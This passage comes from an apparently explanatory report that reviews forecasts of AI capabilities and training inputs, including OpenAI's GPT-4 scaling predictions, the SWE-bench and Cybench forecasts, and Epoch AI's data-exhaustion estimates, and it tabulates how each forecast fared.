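OpenAI was in a much better position, because it could train small models in the same way as the large one. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, it fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

*C* is training compute, *c* is the floor on loss, and *b* is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code with high accuracy.

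It also registered a forecast for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before training finished. This forecast used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and a similar curve for the pass rate:

−average of log(pass rate) = α*C*⁻ᵏ

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI showed in a chart. It was almost as accurate for four of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

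OpenAI didn't need token counts to fit either curve, because it trained its small models the same way as GPT-4 and could use compute in place of parameter and data counts. Outsiders couldn't have fitted the same curves, because they didn't have the small models or know how much compute GPT-4 used.

Even this forecast had a narrow scope. Pass rates near zero are hard to measure, so the method works only for problems that every small model in the fit can solve at least occasionally. That excludes the abilities that matter most for dangerous-capability thresholds, which often appear first in the largest models. OpenAI also showed that a trend can reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, a task where a model has to judge whether a bet was wise from the odds, ignoring the outcome, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better.

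OpenAI assessed its own forecasts and gave no error figures for them. It said it hoped that registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal. At least one open model-building project, Marin, has done this. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* reports that Marin announced an expected loss for a mixture-of-experts model before training it, and that the model did better than expected. The run used about 1/200 of GPT-4's estimated compute.

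### Forecasts from release dates and known scores

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. They used models' release dates and chat ratings, without any figures for training data, model size or compute.

They made two forecasts where they could, one for models with a few simple tools and one for models with the best software anyone had built around them. The outcomes below are the best results from around the end of 2025. The simple-tools result for SWE-bench Verified comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which runs every model with the same minimal software. The other results are Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

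| Benchmark | Forecast, simple tools | Forecast, best software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% | About 74% with simple tools, about 81% at best |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | About 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is expert level) | 0.73 | No forecast | No directly comparable average |

The forecast for the best software on SWE-bench Verified was 6 points too high, within the method's typical error of 9.5 points in backtests on existing models. The forecast for simple tools was 20 points too low, and even the higher Cybench forecast was 16 points too low.

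On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was too high for models using the best software and too low for models using simpler software, because the gap between their scores narrowed. In early 2025, the best software raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 29 points. The forecasters extended the two trends separately and predicted a gap of 33 points, but the actual gap was about 7. Developers had probably trained models to do much of what once required elaborate software, such as testing a fix and trying again. Models learn this mostly through reinforcement learning, so a pre-training token count wouldn't have helped forecasters predict the change.

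Pimpale and colleagues said that their method ignored the new reasoning models and that some of the team therefore thought the forecasts were too conservative. The forecasts did turn out to be too conservative for Cybench and for models using simple tools.

The forecasts of dates are harder to fault, partly because the ranges were so wide. The central forecast was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported about 94% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, close to the central date. For expert-level performance on RE-Bench, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to guide decisions.

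In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues registered formulas that predict a model's performance on hard tasks from its scores on common ones, and the formulas stayed accurate on 20 later models. The team had promised to test the formulas on future models, so it couldn't quietly adjust them afterwards. They covered agent tasks, tasks on which ability seems to appear suddenly, and the gains from techniques such as asking a model to reason step by step.

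This is the best result of any outside forecast here, but the formulas need test scores for the new model, so they can't give a warning before release. The team published its check in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the check also didn't cover the change that made Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts inaccurate.

### Forecasts of the inputs

Anyone who forecasts capabilities more than a year ahead also has to forecast how much data developers will use. Estimates of the supply of training data have mostly been too low.

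In 2020, Finnveden used an estimate that the Common Crawl web archive held slightly more than a trillion tokens, and expected that developers could go at least ten times further by also using books, emails and video. That expectation was right, but the Common Crawl estimate was far too low. Penedo and colleagues later extracted 15 trillion tokens of filtered English text from the archive. In 2023, McAleese cited two other estimates, 3.2 trillion tokens of available text and, from Epoch AI, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. DeepSeek has since trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

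Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022), the best-known forecast of this kind, compared the stock of text with the growth of training datasets. It predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, probably before 2026. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues revised the forecast. They estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

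Most of the change came from two findings about training. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as the sources the first paper had counted as high-quality, and its forecast went wrong mainly because that definition was too narrow. Developers could also repeat text several times with little loss.

The deadline forecast in 2022 has passed, and developers are still adding training text. It is too early to judge the revised forecast. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is 11% of the central estimate of the stock (300 trillion). Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the published totals imply growth of about 1.5-fold a year between the two models. At that rate, a model would use 300 trillion tokens in about 2032, at the end of the revised range.

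Closed developers may be much further along, but the EU form can't be used to tell how far because its top band has no upper limit. OpenAI mentions scarcity on its form, but only of specialised data.

Forecasts of model size, by contrast, have been too high. Frontier models grew about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4. Erdil points out that this trend implied close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but the best models then probably had 200 billion to 400 billion, 25 to 50 times fewer. A forecaster who knew the exact token count but estimated parameters from the trend would have overestimated training compute by at least the same factor.

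Erdil then forecast an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Nobody outside the leading closed developers can score this forecast properly, because those companies don't publish their models' sizes.

### Which way forecasts tend to miss

Most forecasts of capability have been too low. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model in June 2022 would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had expected even slower progress, but the forecasts he made the following year were notably better.

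Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had also been too cautious, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

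Todd based that forecast on four causes of progress: pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computation during use, and better software around the model. All four continued, as Todd expected, but the forecast was still far too low. A total for pre-training data measures part of only one of these causes, so better data figures would not have removed most of this error.

The bias differs between forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues overestimated how well the best software would do on SWE-bench Verified, and Finnveden's averages were close to the trend. The largest underestimates in this section are in mathematics, hacking and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Raising every estimate to correct for those underestimates could make forecasts for other kinds of task too high.

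None of the forecasters covered here used a developer's published token count to predict a frontier model's scores before anyone had tested the model. Only McAleese's forecast used a token count to predict a frontier model's score before its release, and that count was a guess. Finnveden had a published count for PaLM and a leaked one for PaLM-2, but Google had already released both models' scores.

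| Forecast | Inputs | Target | Prediction | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, 2020, checked in 2022 | Parameters and tokens | PaLM's average score | GPT-3 trend | On trend | Single tasks missed both ways |
| Finnveden, updated method, 2023 | Estimated compute | GPT-4's average on four benchmarks | Trend from GPT-3 and PaLM | On trend | Single tasks missed both ways |
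| McAleese, 2023 | Guessed compute, parameters and tokens | GPT-4 on MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% | Token guess probably too low |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Compute and its own small models | GPT-4 on HumanEval | Curve for each of six groups | Close for five groups | Easiest problems overestimated |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | Scores on common benchmarks | Harder tasks, 20 later models | Registered formulas | Accurate | No large error |
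| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | Release date and chat ratings | SWE-bench Verified, simple tools | 54% | About 74% | Agent skills trained into models |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | Release date and chat ratings | SWE-bench Verified, best software | 87% | About 81% | Gain from software shrank |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 2025 | Release date and chat ratings | Cybench, best software | 66% | About 82% | Reasoning models left out |
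| Todd, 2025 | Trends in four causes of progress | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Pace of progress underestimated |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Text supply and dataset growth | End of high-quality text | Probably before 2026 | Developers still adding text | Good text defined too narrowly |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 | Text supply and dataset growth | Full use of public text | 2026 to 2032 | Still open | Too early to score |
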